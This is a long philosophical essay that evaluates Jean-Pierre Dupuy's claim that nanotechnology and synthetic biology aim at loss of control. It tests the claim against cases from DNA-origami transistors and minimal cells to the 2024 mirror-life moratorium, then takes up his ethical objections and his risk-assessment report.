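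Later researchers wanted more precision. *Self-assembly of carbon nanotubes into two-dimensional geometries using DNA origami templates* describes an attempt to use folded DNA as a circuit board for crossed nanotubes. One of several crossings behaved like a stable transistor, a poor yield for building circuits. By 2020, Zheng, Fagan and colleagues, in *DNA-directed nanofabrication of high-performance carbon nanotube field-effect transistors*, could line up nanotubes over a centimetre with the direction and spacing they chose. Engineers in this line of work have borrowed from biology to get more control, so Dupuy's example is evidence against his argument.

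### Assembled or organised

Bensaude-Vincent (2006), in *Self-Assembly, Self-Organization*, puts the Technion transistor in a class she calls hybridization, in which designers take parts from living things, use them in their own machines and keep strict control of the process.

She reports that scientists disagree about how to distinguish self-assembly from self-organization. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart distinguish them by the end state. Self-assembly works best under conditions fixed beforehand, whereas the final state of a self-organizing system, such as an embryo, may change when the conditions do. The physicist Richard Jones distinguishes them by energy, because self-assembled things settle into equilibrium while self-organizing ones need a constant supply. The chemist George Whitesides calls both self-assembly. The transistor is self-assembled according to Kirschner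 and Gerhart's test.

Bensaude-Vincent also cites a survey by Sabine Maasen and Mario Kaiser, who found that scientists published 86 papers on self-assembly in 1990 and 5,741 in 2005. Only 176 of the 2005 papers, about 3 per cent, dealt with self-organization. This is a rough measure, since many chemists use the two words interchangeably, but it doesn't suggest that the profession was strongly drawn to systems it can't master.

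She does identify one approach that "explicitly aims at losing control", and here she sides with Dupuy. Carlo Montemagno, an engineer at UCLA, planned to make tiny membrane bubbles that fire like neurons and to connect them into a system that recognises patterns in incomplete data. He wrote that he wanted "emergent properties", meaning abilities that none of the parts has by itself. But he doesn't mention losing control in the words she quotes, and she notes that he gave each unit a specific task, as a clockmaker would. He wanted the system to recognise patterns, though he may not have known how the bubbles would share the work, just as Arthur Samuel didn't know what weights his checkers program would settle on.

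The French chemist Jean-Marie Lehn comes closer to Dupuy's description. Popular writers compare self-assembly to shaking a box of car parts and getting a car. To explain Lehn's method, Bensaude-Vincent fills the box with the parts of every possible car, from a 2CV to a Formula 1 racer, and the car that comes out depends on which parts fit together. She says chemists who work this way have to be prepared for unexpected results. She compares them to a ship's pilot, who uses winds and currents he didn't make and knows that any voyage may go wrong. A pilot gives up some control but still wants to reach the port.

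Some surprises from living parts are unwelcome. She cites a Berkeley team that tried to build a communication system out of bacteria, using their natural tendency to pair up and exchange DNA. So many bacteria joined together that they formed huge clumps, which the team had trouble separating. Although students of self-organization would find these clumps interesting, the engineers wanted the bacteria to transmit a signal.

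### Life from scratch

In the Metanexus essay, Dupuy says that "making life from scratch" has become a formal discipline under the innocuous name of synthetic biology. That describes only part of the field, much of which involves giving microbes new genes so that they make a drug or a fuel. François Képès, writing in Annales des Mines' *Des nanotechnologies à la biologie de synthèse* (2010), defines synthetic biology as the engineering of biology and expects it to grow much as the computer industry did thirty years earlier.

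A smaller group openly wanted to make life from scratch. Rasmussen, Chen and colleagues described their plans in *Transitions from Nonliving to Living Matter*, published in *Science* in February 2004. One of the seven authors, Norman Packard, worked for ProtoLife, a company based in Venice. It is very probably the company Dupuy praised at Innsbruck for admitting its aims.

Makers of artificial life would call a cluster of molecules alive if it continually regenerates itself, copies itself and can evolve. The simplest design they could think of had a container, a metabolism and a molecule such as DNA to carry information. Some researchers hoped to reach this goal by stripping down an existing bacterium, and others by combining lifeless chemicals. Steen Rasmussen and Liaohai Chen designed a minute droplet of fatty molecules with a relative of DNA anchored to its surface. They showed that its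 chemistry could use light to make more of the fatty molecules, but the rest of the design was still a plan.

This is the best evidence for Dupuy so far, because the ability to evolve is part of the specification. Packard and the philosopher Mark Bedau were also working on a statistical test for open-endedness, a term they used for the continued ability to invent new properties. When they wrote, only two systems had passed: life on Earth, judged partly from fossils, and human technology, judged from patents. People trying to make artificial cells were therefore also looking for something very close to what Dupuy means by the radically new.

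Makers of artificial life had other aims too. One of the workshop speakers proposed keeping artificial cells alive in tiny channels under computer control, partly so that researchers could program them to do useful jobs. Bedau recommended an attitude of "cautious courage". A cell that keeps developing new properties may stop doing its job, and the article doesn't explain how a cell could do both. Dupuy's complaint that cyberneticians never reconciled design with autonomy fairly applies to these successors.

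Begley (2004) interviewed several researchers for the *Wall Street Journal* article *Researchers seek to create a living cell*. Bedau thought a cell made from scratch was at least ten years away and would make possible technologies "we can't even imagine now". Rasmussen said the pieces were all there and the question was how to get the thing to reproduce. Begley, not the scientists she quotes, asked whether they would be able to control their creations. Ten years later nobody had made such a cell, so control was still a question about the future.

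### The Ilulissat Statement

In June 2007 scientists met at Ilulissat, in Greenland, to discuss what would happen when biology and nanotechnology combined. In *The Ilulissat Statement*, Ball (2007) published the text they agreed on, with 18 names including his own. The signatories predict that in fifty years synthetic biology will be as pervasive as electronics, and say that its impacts are "impossible to predict" at such an early stage. That uncertainty does not support Dupuy, because they say the same about electronics, which engineers hardly developed in order to lose control of it. They ask for protective measures against accidents and abuse, and want synthetic cells that achieve their purposes "while creating as few problems as possible".

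Dupuy quotes two phrases in connection with the statement, but neither is in the text that Ball published. One, about "the construction or redesign of biological systems components that do not naturally exist", appears as a definition of the field in Mongabay's *Scientists call for global push to advance synthetic biology* (2007). Its references include a press release from the Kavli Foundation, which sponsored the meeting, and Dupuy may have used the same release. The other phrase is a promise of "a free-living organism that can grow and replicate" within a few years. The nearest passage in the statement is a prediction that researchers will probably turn artificial genomes into "functioning single-cell factories" in time, and a factory is built to make a known product.

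The signatories admitted that they didn't know whether it was better to design such cells or to let them evolve. Two of them, McEuen and Dekker (2008), write in *Synthesizing the Future* that biologists dream of controlling life as engineers control the layout of a chip, while engineers dream of evolving things that build themselves. McEuen and Dekker call the alternatives Maxwell's "hypercontrol" and Mendel's "shuffle-and-see", after the physicist and the monk whose work started the two traditions.

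Shuffle-and-see is a fair name for what Dupuy has in mind, and he would have done better to quote McEuen and Dekker than Kevin Kelly, because they are working physicists. But they treat it as one method of reaching a specific goal. They also expect people to take "full control of genome changes" from one generation to the next before choosing between the methods. They "prefer not to emulate" nature's way of handling the risks of innovation, which is an occasional large die-off.

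### A genome written, cut down and set loose in a flask

John Glass, one of the Ilulissat signatories, worked at the J. Craig Venter Institute in Maryland. In May 2010 Daniel Gibson and colleagues there announced a bacterium with a genome they had made from chemicals. They had copied nearly all of the genome's roughly 1.08 million letters from a natural bacterium, *Mycoplasma mycoides*. They put the genome into a cell of a related species, and the cell then grew and divided under the new genome's control. Venter said the new cell was the first self-replicating species "whose parent is a computer", although the recipient cell had supplied everything except the genome.

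The surprises in this project were errors in the DNA sequence. One missing letter, in a gene the cell needs to copy its DNA, delayed the team for weeks. When they read the genome of the living cell, they found eight more letters they hadn't meant to change, a repeated passage of 85 letters, and a stray piece of DNA from *E. coli*, a gut bacterium in which they had grown parts of the sequence. None of these stopped the cell from growing, and the team reported them as departures from the design. They had also written coded "watermarks" into the genome, including their own names, so that anyone could distinguish their cell from a natural one.

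Clyde Hutchison and colleagues, including Glass, next tried to remove every gene the cell could do without. They wanted a cell so simple that biologists could learn what each of its genes does. Their first design, based mainly on what biologists already knew, didn't produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes at random to see which losses the cells could survive. They found that many genes are not strictly necessary, but a cell grows very slowly without them. After three rounds of design and testing, they reported in 2016 that they had cut the genome from 901 genes to 473. They didn't know the specific functions of 149 of the remaining genes.

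The team did not know what 149 of the genes did, nearly a third of the smallest genome they could make work. This illustrates Dupuy's point that engineers can build things before they understand them. It also conflicts with Vico's view that people know what they have made. But the team had set out to remove this kind of ignorance, and the 149 genes became a list of things to find out. The cells also came in strange shapes and sizes, which researchers, again including Glass, treated as a fault and repaired. In 2021 they reported that a version with 19 genes put back divided normally, and that seven of the 19 accounted for the difference.

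Biologists at Indiana University, led by Jay Lennon, then tested whether a cell with almost no genes to spare could still evolve, since nearly every mutation might be expected to harm it. They grew a close relative of the minimal cell, with 493 genes, for 2,000 generations, and published the results in 2023. Stripping down the genome had reduced the cell's fitness by more than half, but the cells evolved to regain all of the lost fitness by the end of the experiment.

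Lennon's group was glad of this, which fits Dupuy and Roure's picture of an engineer who is as much an explorer as a builder. The group had made the surprise possible and then watched for it. But the cells lived in a rich laboratory broth, and Lennon was studying how evolution works, not how to build anything. The experiment also bears on Dupuy's premise that whoever makes life wants its power to produce novelty. The team that made the minimal cell wanted one that was fully understood, and nobody designed it to evolve. It evolved because any cell that copies its DNA makes mistakes.

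### Enzymes bred to order

Directed evolution is a way of improving a molecule without knowing how to design a better one. Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at Caltech, used it in the early 1990s on subtilisin, an enzyme that breaks down proteins. Enzymes usually work in water, but she wanted this one to work in dimethylformamide, a solvent that disables it. She made copies of its gene with random errors, put them into bacteria and tested the enzymes they produced. She then introduced new errors into the gene of the best enzyme and tested again. In the third generation she found an enzyme that worked 256 times better in the solvent than the original. It had ten mutations, and nobody could have predicted their combined effect.

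Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2016 her laboratory had used the method to produce an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, which no known living thing does.

She fits the narrower version of Dupuy's claim almost perfectly because, like Samuel, she succeeded by getting a result she couldn't have specified. Unlike Lennon, she was also an engineer with a practical purpose. Yet she gave up very little control. The variants arose by chance, but she decided which of them had descendants, and she had to start every generation because an enzyme can't copy itself.

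She could lose control over what the test selected for. Researchers in the field have a saying, "you get what you screen for". A chemist who wants an enzyme that digests wood, but tests it on a convenient dye, may end up with one that is very good at digesting the dye rather than wood. This is the same problem as in Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, but on a smaller scale, where the worst outcome is a wasted year.

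Among these cases, the transistor, the synthetic genome and the minimal cell don't fit Dupuy's description, because their makers wanted a planned result and regarded departures from it as faults or gaps in their knowledge. Lehn, Lennon and Arnold wanted results they couldn't specify, but they could still stop the work. The researchers who hoped for artificial cells with open-ended evolution come closest to his full claim. If they succeeded, their creations would reproduce without help and could keep changing, and a computer-controlled channel might not contain them forever. In 2004 this group was small and had not made such a cell.

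### Asilomar and the mirror bacteria

Even if few researchers want to lose control, Dupuy thinks they may be unable to restrain themselves when a project looks dangerous. He compares the Ilulissat Statement with the rules that biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975. In the Metanexus essay, he writes that the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves "had fallen to pieces" within a few years because technological advance and "the greed of the marketplace" allowed no limits.

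The comparison is loose, since the Ilulissat signatories asked for a system of good practice but didn't set one out. The history is also more favourable to Asilomar than Dupuy allows. The biologists there agreed to match the strictness of containment to the risk of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It relaxed them from the late 1970s, while the first biotechnology companies were growing, so Dupuy has some reason to suspect commercial pressure. But researchers had also gathered evidence that the common experiments were much safer than they had feared. Relaxing the guidelines in response to new evidence doesn't necessarily mean they failed, and they still apply in a much revised form.

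Asilomar is a weak test, because the biologists there wanted to continue their work and found a way to. A better test came in December 2024, when 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* about mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and it could spread through people, animals and plants.

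Nobody had made such a bacterium, and the scientists thought that doing so would take at least ten years. They called for relinquishment, in Bill Joy's sense of the word, asking that nobody try to make one unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. They also asked funding bodies not to fund such attempts. They went further than the biologists at Asilomar because they didn't think that engineered safeguards would be enough.

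Some of the signatories had worked towards what they now opposed. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had received American public money for research on a mirror cell, which she gave up. Venter signed, as did Glass, Drew Endy and Petra Schwille, all three of whom had signed the Ilulissat Statement. These scientists asked everyone to stop when they concluded that they might really create an organism beyond anyone's control, which Dupuy might have expected them to regard as the ultimate success.

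In February 2025 scientists and others met at Asilomar to mark fifty years since the first meeting there, and many of them signed a similar appeal. Conferences in Paris and Manchester followed that year. By then the argument was mostly about how far short of a whole mirror cell researchers should stop. Single mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and they may make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down. The 2024 warning had said work on them should continue. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, nevertheless argued in *Nature* against letting fears about mirror organisms hold back research on the molecules.

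The mirror biologists are strong evidence against Dupuy's claim that the makers of artificial life take non-mastery as their aim, because they had no product to protect and gave up the project for fear of not mastering it. Dupuy could say that this restraint has required little sacrifice so far, since no company sells mirror bacteria, the useful molecules can be made without them, and the appeals are not binding. He blamed the market for what happened after Asilomar, and there is no market for mirror bacteria yet to put pressure on anyone. The restraint will be harder to maintain if chemists get close enough for a determined laboratory to make mirror bacteria cheaply.

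## The objection to remaking human beings

Dupuy's deepest objection to remaking life and mind concerns what people have to think of themselves before they can treat a human being as something to design. It would hold even without the risk of a laboratory accident, which worried the scientists who gave up mirror life. He makes the objection most fully in the Metanexus essay, whose title calls cybernetics an "antihumanism".

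### The seesaw

Dupuy says that when the mind treats itself as a machine, two distinct but closely related minds are involved. The first is the mind as maker. If thinking is a mechanism, the maker can hope to alter minds or build them to order, which no earlier psychologist had dreamed of doing. The second is the mind as the thing made, an object that anyone with the right tools may reshape. The second mind's status falls as the first's rises.

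If parents could reshape their child's mind, choosing how ambitious or placid the child would be, they would need reasons for their choice. Dupuy says that people with such powers will need extra will and conscience to decide what they ought not to do. But the theory behind these powers treats will and conscience as the workings of a blind mechanism, and meaning as a mere appearance. He asks in whose name people are then supposed to use these powers. Since they find no guidance in nature, they have to impose values on it from outside, as if they weren't part of it. The attempt to return the mind to nature therefore ends up placing the mind outside nature, and makes it "a demigod in relation to itself".

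The argument assumes that a machine can't have real reasons, which is doubtful. A cash register is a machine, but the total it prints is right or wrong, and a complete account of its circuits wouldn't change whether it is right. A judge whose brain is a mechanism could likewise have good or bad reasons for a verdict. Some people who think the mind is a machine regard reasons as illusions, but thinking the mind is a machine doesn't require this.

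Dupuy's objection is stronger if engineers can change the wishes by which people would judge the result. Parents who wonder whether to make a child placid might ask whether the child would later be glad of it. If they can also make the child glad, they learn nothing from the answer. C. S. Lewis argued similarly in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that people able to remould everyone's conscience would have only their own impulses to guide them. This difficulty would arise with any method of shaping people that worked well enough, whether or not the mind is a machine. Schooling could be such a method, although so far children have usually remained able to disagree with their teachers.

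The German philosopher Martin Heidegger had interpreted cybernetics in the opposite way. On Dupuy's account, Heidegger thought modern philosophers had put man in God's place, so that things had value only if they served human purposes. He therefore saw technology as fulfilling humanism instead of threatening it, and cybernetics, the science of steering, as humanism's high point. Dupuy replies that French thinkers steeped in Heidegger used cybernetics to attack the conscious, wilful human subject that Heidegger thought it glorified. The psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, for instance, replaced Freud's unconscious death wish with the senseless repetition of an automaton. Dupuy still accepts part of Heidegger's reading, and concludes that cybernetics was both the height of humanism and its undoing.

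### The shame of being born

At the start of *The Human Condition*, Hannah Arendt describes a future man possessed by a "rebellion against human existence as it has been given". She says he wants to exchange that existence, a free gift from nowhere, "secularly speaking", for something he has made himself. The given here includes birth, mortality and nature. Dupuy sees the same rebellion in the NBIC convergence. One scenario in the NSF's 2002 volume contains the words "No death", and Ray Kurzweil regards death at any age as a calamity and a problem to be overcome.

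Dupuy accepts that people have always altered what they were given, for example with spectacles and vaccines. He doesn't believe in a fixed human nature that technology could violate, and he describes the human condition as an inextricable mixture of the given and the made. He opposes the wish to leave nothing given. But nobody could fulfil that wish, because a woman whose parents had chosen all her genes would still not have chosen them herself. Her body would be as much given to her as anyone's is now, though by parents she could thank or blame for it, which might well be bad for families.

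Dupuy thinks the revolt against being born is more fundamental than the revolt against death. He takes the idea from Günther Anders, Arendt's first husband and, like her, a student of Heidegger, who published *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human") in 1956. Anders begins his account with diary entries from California. In March 1942 he visited a technology exhibition with a man he calls T. Whenever a complicated machine started working, T. lowered his eyes and fell silent. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed to show such clumsy, outdated tools beside the machines.

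Anders called this Promethean shame, shame at the humiliatingly high quality of things people have made. He believed T. was ashamed that he came from the blind and very old-fashioned process of conception and birth, while engineers had calculated every detail of the machines. Anders also mentioned an American air force instructor who told his cadets that man was a "faulty construction". Manufacturers could redesign their products every day, but people who built rockets had almost the same bodies as cave dwellers.

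Anders first considers the objection that we made these machines ourselves and naturally feel proud of them. He asks who "we" are, since only a small minority of researchers, inventors and experts could claim the machines as their own work. To the other 99 per cent, the machines were strange objects, and even factory workers couldn't see their own skill in the finished product. According to Anders, nobody who sees a computer working for the first time congratulates himself on belonging to the species that built it. Instead, in the English version quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), "the machine half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame".

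This is a fair answer for onlookers, but it doesn't address the makers' pride, and Dupuy is writing about makers. Lecerf (2021), in *Intelligence artificielle, délégation de tâches et dégradation des facultés humaines*, finds the same division in the match that the go champion Lee Sedol lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016. The engineers were proud, and Lecerf believes that Lee was ashamed, citing his later retirement. But a champion who can no longer be the best has an ordinary reason to retire, so Lee's retirement need not mean he wished he had been manufactured.

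To people who said they had never seen this kind of shame, Anders replied that shame hides itself, and that ashamed people may act brazenly to conceal it. Both bashful and brazen behaviour then count as evidence of shame. Dupuy's claim that engineers want to make life whether or not they admit it has the same fault. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from the left that Anders blames mechanization for a condition that may have more to do with capitalism. Anders thought that workers longed to overcome the physical limits that kept them from meeting the demands of production, but a worker who wants to be as fast as a machine may simply be afraid of losing his job.

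Dupuy also alters Anders's idea by explaining it through Jean-Paul Sartre. In his version, free beings can't bear not to be the foundation of their own existence, so they try to become their own makers and owe their freedom to nobody else. Anders called that attitude Promethean pride and thought it typical of the nineteenth-century self-made man. T., by contrast, didn't mind owing his existence to others. He was hurt that nobody had made him, and would have been happy to be somebody's product. Kurzweil, who says that the essence of the human species is to expand its boundaries, sounds much more like the proud man than like T. Promethean shame may describe some of the people who would buy enhancements, but it poorly describes those who promote them.

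### Playing God

Dupuy says that supporters of the NBIC convergence expect their critics to accuse them of playing God. A spokesman for the ETC Group, a campaigning organization, said something similar in June 2007, after researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute moved the genome of one species of bacterium into another. "For the first time, God has competition," he announced. Dupuy points out that the group had misunderstood the achievement. He also thinks such remarks help the convergence's supporters, who can then dismiss all their critics as religious.

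Dupuy doesn't share the complaint, and he thinks it misrepresents the Bible. He argues that gods who jealously punish human pride are Greek, whereas the Bible presents man as co-creator of the world with God. He relies on the biophysicist Henri Atlan, who is also a Talmudic scholar. Atlan studied Jewish stories about the golem, an artificial man, and found that, unlike the Faust legend, they don't condemn human creativity, at least at first. In these stories, people become fully human by creating things in imitation of God.

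Dupuy retells a thirteenth-century golem tale he heard from Atlan. The prophet Jeremiah makes a golem, which proves that he has understood the laws of creation. The golem can talk, and it immediately asks whether he realises what confusion he has caused. From now on, when people meet a man in the street, they won't know whether God or Jeremiah made him. Jeremiah hadn't thought of that. He asks the golem what to do, and on its advice he unmakes it. The moral is that people should seek the knowledge that would let them create a man but refrain from using it, whereas Bill Joy would have stopped them from acquiring it.

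Like the golem, Dupuy objects to confusion rather than presumption. He argues that every free society depends on some principle of self-limitation, and that people have to set their own limits because religion and science have stripped nature of its moral authority. Rousseau wanted citizens to regard the laws they had made as external to them, like the laws of nature. But Dupuy said at Innsbruck that if people remake nature to suit their wishes, nothing external remains. He asked what people could then base their limits on, and admitted that he had no ready-made solution.

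For this reason, Dupuy is less troubled by scientists who claim to be God's equals than by those who say they have done nothing unusual because living and non-living matter were never really different. He calls this second attitude false humility and considers it the height of pride.

### Whether there is a line to defend

Dupuy's main target is Philip Ball, the science writer who published the Ilulissat Statement. Ball (2007) reported that many people at the Greenland meeting thought it more or less meaningless to talk of "creating life". He believed that trying to list criteria for life encourages the idea that life appears when matter crosses a threshold. He saw this idea as a remnant of vitalism, the belief that living things contain something special that other matter lacks. The same argument appeared that month in an unsigned *Nature* editorial, which Dupuy attributes to Ball. Etxeberria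 and Ruiz-Mirazo (2009) quote the editorial's attack on the "popular notion" of a "clear threshold", and relate it to the view that definitions of life change with scientific practice.

In *Philip Ball ponders life and how to make it*, Ball accepts that it is hard to call anything alive unless it copies itself or has a metabolism. He denies that life is a particular state that scientists can define with a set of criteria, but he does not deny that living and non-living things differ.

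Viruses are a good test of whether it matters if something counts as alive. Outside a cell, a virus has no metabolism and can't reproduce, but inside one it uses the cell's machinery to make more viruses, and it evolves. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but they still study and fight them. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, in New York State, announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. People could worry about this without deciding whether the researchers had created life, because the virus can paralyse children.

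A distinction can have doubtful cases and still have clear cases on either side. Dupuy observes that it is meaningless to call a DNA molecule alive, and fears that the distinction between living and non-living things disappears at the scale of nanotechnology. In the darkness of dreams, he writes, a living cat is no different from a dead one. But people can tell houses from ruins even though a single brick is neither. Dupuy also treats the distinction between living and non-living as if it were the distinction between life and death. A stone is neither alive nor dead, and uncertainty about whether viruses are alive doesn't make it uncertain whether a cat has died.

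Dupuy says that the distinction between living and nonliving things is among the most essential humanity has had from the beginning. That may be so, but people haven't always thought of it as a barrier. Ball (2016), in *Man Made*, describes the Roman poet Virgil's recipe for making bees, which involves beating a calf to death and leaving it on a bed of thyme and cinnamon. Romans who believed this thought a carcass could produce living creatures, but they presumably still distinguished living things from dead ones.

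A blurred boundary can be useful once people agree where to draw the line. Doctors used to treat a stopped heart as the sign of death. Ventilators then made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so many countries adopted loss of brain function as a second test. Doctors needed it to decide when they could switch off the ventilator or remove organs for transplant. Other people can manage without a precise definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life* notes that most people avoid the problem of defining life, sometimes by accepting fuzzy boundaries, though a definition may help in fields such as synthetic biology.

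The debate about embryos gives Dupuy better support. Manufactured Gods (2007), a blog, quotes the *Nature* editorial as recommending the use of synthetic biology's view of life against religious dogma about the embryo, specifically the belief that a "divine spark" suddenly gives value to a fertilised egg. Dupuy is therefore right that people who deny the threshold are doing more than reporting a fact about molecules.

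Yet people can set limits on a gradual process. In 1990 the British Parliament banned researchers from keeping human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A definite number is easy to enforce, even though an embryo's nature doesn't suddenly change on the fourteenth day. For about 25 years the rule hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long outside the body. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed work beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research.

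Dupuy could fairly say that people are likely to change a limit set by agreement when it gets in their way. But the distinction he defends, between living and non-living matter, would not have prevented that. A fertilised egg is alive, and so were the egg and sperm that formed it, so the distinction gives no basis for deciding when to stop.

### Suicide attacks

Dupuy predicts that scientists who deny the difference that life makes will be capable of violence as horrifying as suicide terrorism. He argues that even the most brutal killers used to be attached to their own lives. A suicide attacker is both killer and victim, so the usual distinctions no longer apply and nobody can deter him.

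The analogy doesn't work. A suicide attacker may blur the line between killer and victim, but he knows the difference between the living and the dead, and his attack depends on it. Nobody can deter him, because he is willing to die. A biologist who sees no sharp line between life and chemistry still wants to live and is as easy to deter as anyone else.

In the Innsbruck lecture, Dupuy offers a much better explanation of how people can use technology to kill on a huge scale, which is that they do it from a distance. He retells a fable that Anders wrote in 1932. A woman called Mrs Glü is at the top of a tower when she sees her son in the street below, looking as small as a toy, and then sees a truck that also looks like a toy hit him. She refuses to come down, screaming that she will go mad down there. Dupuy adds that Hiroshima also looked like a toy city from the air. The men who bombed it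 were six miles up, and that distance let them do it without a theory that life is unreal.

### The widower's answer

Dupuy ends the Metanexus essay with a story he heard from his friend Heinz von Foerster, one of the founders of the second cybernetics. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl had survived Auschwitz and returned to his practice in Vienna in 1945. A husband and wife had come back to the city from different camps, each astonished to find the other alive. About six months later, the wife died of an illness she had caught in the camp. Her husband fell into despair, and none of his friends could rouse him from it. Eventually he went to see Frankl.

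After several long conversations, Frankl asked the man to imagine that God had given Frankl the power to create a woman just like the man's wife. She would remember all the couple's conversations and jokes, and the man wouldn't be able to tell the two women apart. Frankl asked if he would like him to do it. The man was silent for a while, then said, "No thank you, doctor!" They shook hands, and the man left and started a new life.

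Frankl explained that people see themselves through the eyes of others. The man had become blind when his wife died, and he could see again once he realised this. Dupuy draws another lesson from the Greek myth of Alcmena. Zeus took the form of her husband, Amphitryon, to spend a night with her. Every reason she had for loving Amphitryon applied equally to Zeus in disguise, yet it was Amphitryon she loved. Dupuy concludes that nobody loves a list of characteristics, and that even the most perfect simulation leaves something out. He fears that people who want to remake the world know its inhabitants only as such lists, and that love would become incomprehensible if they succeeded.

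A functionalist, who thinks a mind is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, would say that an exact working copy of the wife would have a mind just like hers. But a functionalist can also understand why the widower refused. Dupuy himself says that Zeus and Amphitryon can be distinguished only "numerically", meaning that they are two and not one, and that difference is enough to explain wanting one and not the other. A man who has lost his grandfather's watch may not want an identical one, though he doesn't suppose that the original contained a secret ingredient. The copy of the wife would never have married the widower or been in a camp, and she would remember things that had happened to somebody else. She would lack a shared past with him, which a watch can have as well as a person. Alcmena's story is weak evidence that a copy lacks "something" more, since she noticed no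 difference all night.

The widower's answer would be more awkward for Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters in survival is the continuity of memory and character, and that a perfect replica could be about as good as the original. On that view, the widower refused something very close to his wife's return. Many people will share his reaction, and it counts against Parfit's view to some extent. But the story is about one man, and another widower might have accepted the replica.

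Dupuy may still be right to fear how designing human beings would affect those who do it. Someone who orders goods to a specification will accept any item that meets it and send back one that doesn't, and parents who thought of their children this way would not love them in the ordinary sense. But choosing by description doesn't always lead to this attitude. Couples who adopt often read a file about the child first, and a year later they wouldn't exchange that child for one with a better file.

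## Ethical assessment beyond the calculation of risk

Dupuy had the difficult task of turning objections like these into advice for a government when he and Françoise Roure wrote their official report of November 2004. The innovation and business section shared by two advisory councils, the Conseil général des mines and its counterpart for information technology, put the report on its work programme to prepare an evaluation of French policy on nanotechnology. The report's readers would be officials who had to fund or regulate the field.

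Dupuy and Roure argue that France must not fall behind in nanotechnology, which they treat as a matter of national sovereignty. They also want to avoid another revolt like the one against genetically modified crops, so they propose that the public agree on ethical limits before the markets grow. They say that research on toxicity is essential but will provide only a small part of what citizens want to know.

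They also consider ordinary dangers. They point out that the state ultimately pays when an industrial material makes people ill, and they expected asbestos to cost €1 billion in sickness cover in 2005. Experts agreed that nobody could predict the properties of manufactured nanoparticles, yet little money was going into studying them. The American government planned to spend $982 million on civilian nanotechnology in 2005, while its Environmental Protection Agency expected to need $5 million to study the toxicity of nanomaterials. Nanosafe, a European project on the risks of nanoparticles, had €300,000.

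### What counts as a risk

For Dupuy and Roure, a risk has three elements: a possible harm, a rough estimate of how likely it is, and a population whose "utilities" (the economist's measure of how well off people are by their own standards) are used to measure the size of the harm.

The danger to workers in a factory that handles carbon nanotubes fits this definition of risk. Lung disease is plainly bad, doctors can follow the workers and estimate how many fall ill, and the workers are the people harmed. The "change of civilisation" that the NSF predicts nanotechnology will bring doesn't fit. Dupuy and Roure say that nobody could judge whether such a change would be good or bad, estimate how likely it is, or add up its effects on everyone's utility.

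In *Les défis éthiques des nanotechnologies* (2006), Dupuy argues that more research would not remove the difficulty, because people's values will change, partly because of the technologies they choose now. *Splicing Life*, a 1982 report on genetic engineering by an American presidential commission, foresaw that people might come to think differently about personal identity, but called this an uncertainty. Dupuy criticises the report and calls the possible change a radical indeterminacy, because there is no fact yet to be uncertain about.

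The contraceptive pill is an example of what Dupuy means. An official who tried in 1950 to assess the pill in advance would have had to decide whether more sex outside marriage was a harm. Many people thought so then, but many of their grandchildren don't, partly because of the pill. The official couldn't have used better statistics to decide whose values to apply.

Dupuy estimates that 90 per cent of what he has read on the ethics of nanotechnology confuses ethics with risk management, which he considers as serious a mistake as a physicist confusing mass with weight. But he goes too far when he says that the ethical questions raised by advanced technologies meet none of the three conditions. His example, a "change of civilisation", is unusually vague. Nobody can judge the whole industrial revolution as simply good or bad, but people could and did make that judgement about child labour in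 cotton mills. An assessor can break down much of a large change in this way, leaving mainly the change in people's standards of judgement.

Dupuy also mocks the idea of assigning probabilities to future systems of values. Some philosophers have since tried something similar for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. His criticism has some merit, because they still have no agreed way to compare how much is at stake under different theories.

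### Five kinds of effect

To get away from the word "risk", Dupuy and Roure speak of effects, and they distinguish five kinds.

Effects on domination concern who has power over whom. Their examples include a handful of firms that own the means of producing and reproducing life, and people who are angry because they no longer control what they eat. They think these effects explain most of the public's hostility to new technologies. In his February 2004 article, Dupuy adds that the argument tends to shift, in the psychoanalytic sense, from power to risk. An opponent of genetically modified crops may say that the food is unsafe when he mainly objects that one company owns the seed, so tests showing that the food is safe won't satisfy him.

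Viewing nature as a machine changes how people relate to it. If nature is already a kind of artefact, it makes little sense to ask how far people may go in altering it. Dupuy and Roure give the example of gene therapy, which most participants in the debate accepted for repairing a defect but rejected for improving on normal abilities. Dupuy and Roure expect nanobiotechnology to break down this distinction. For example, an implant that restores a deaf person's hearing might also pick up sounds that nobody else can hear.

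The effects on knowledge come from learning about nature by remaking it, which blurs the difference between discovery and invention. Patent law depends on that difference, and Dupuy and Roure cite the disputes over patents on living things. A later case suggests that courts can still distinguish discovery from invention. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that a company couldn't patent a human gene just for isolating it, but could patent a version made in a laboratory by copying only the coding parts.

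Under effects on ethics, Dupuy and Roure raise the problem of people having far more to decide while coming to see their own will as a mechanism. A medical case that Dutch doctors published in 2004 partly illustrates this. A 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease had electrodes in his brain. With the current on he could move but became manic, and with it off he was lucid but bedridden. The doctors had to choose which state he should be in when he decided about his treatment. They asked him with the current off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. A machine had altered his will, but he and his doctors still found a reasonable way to decide.

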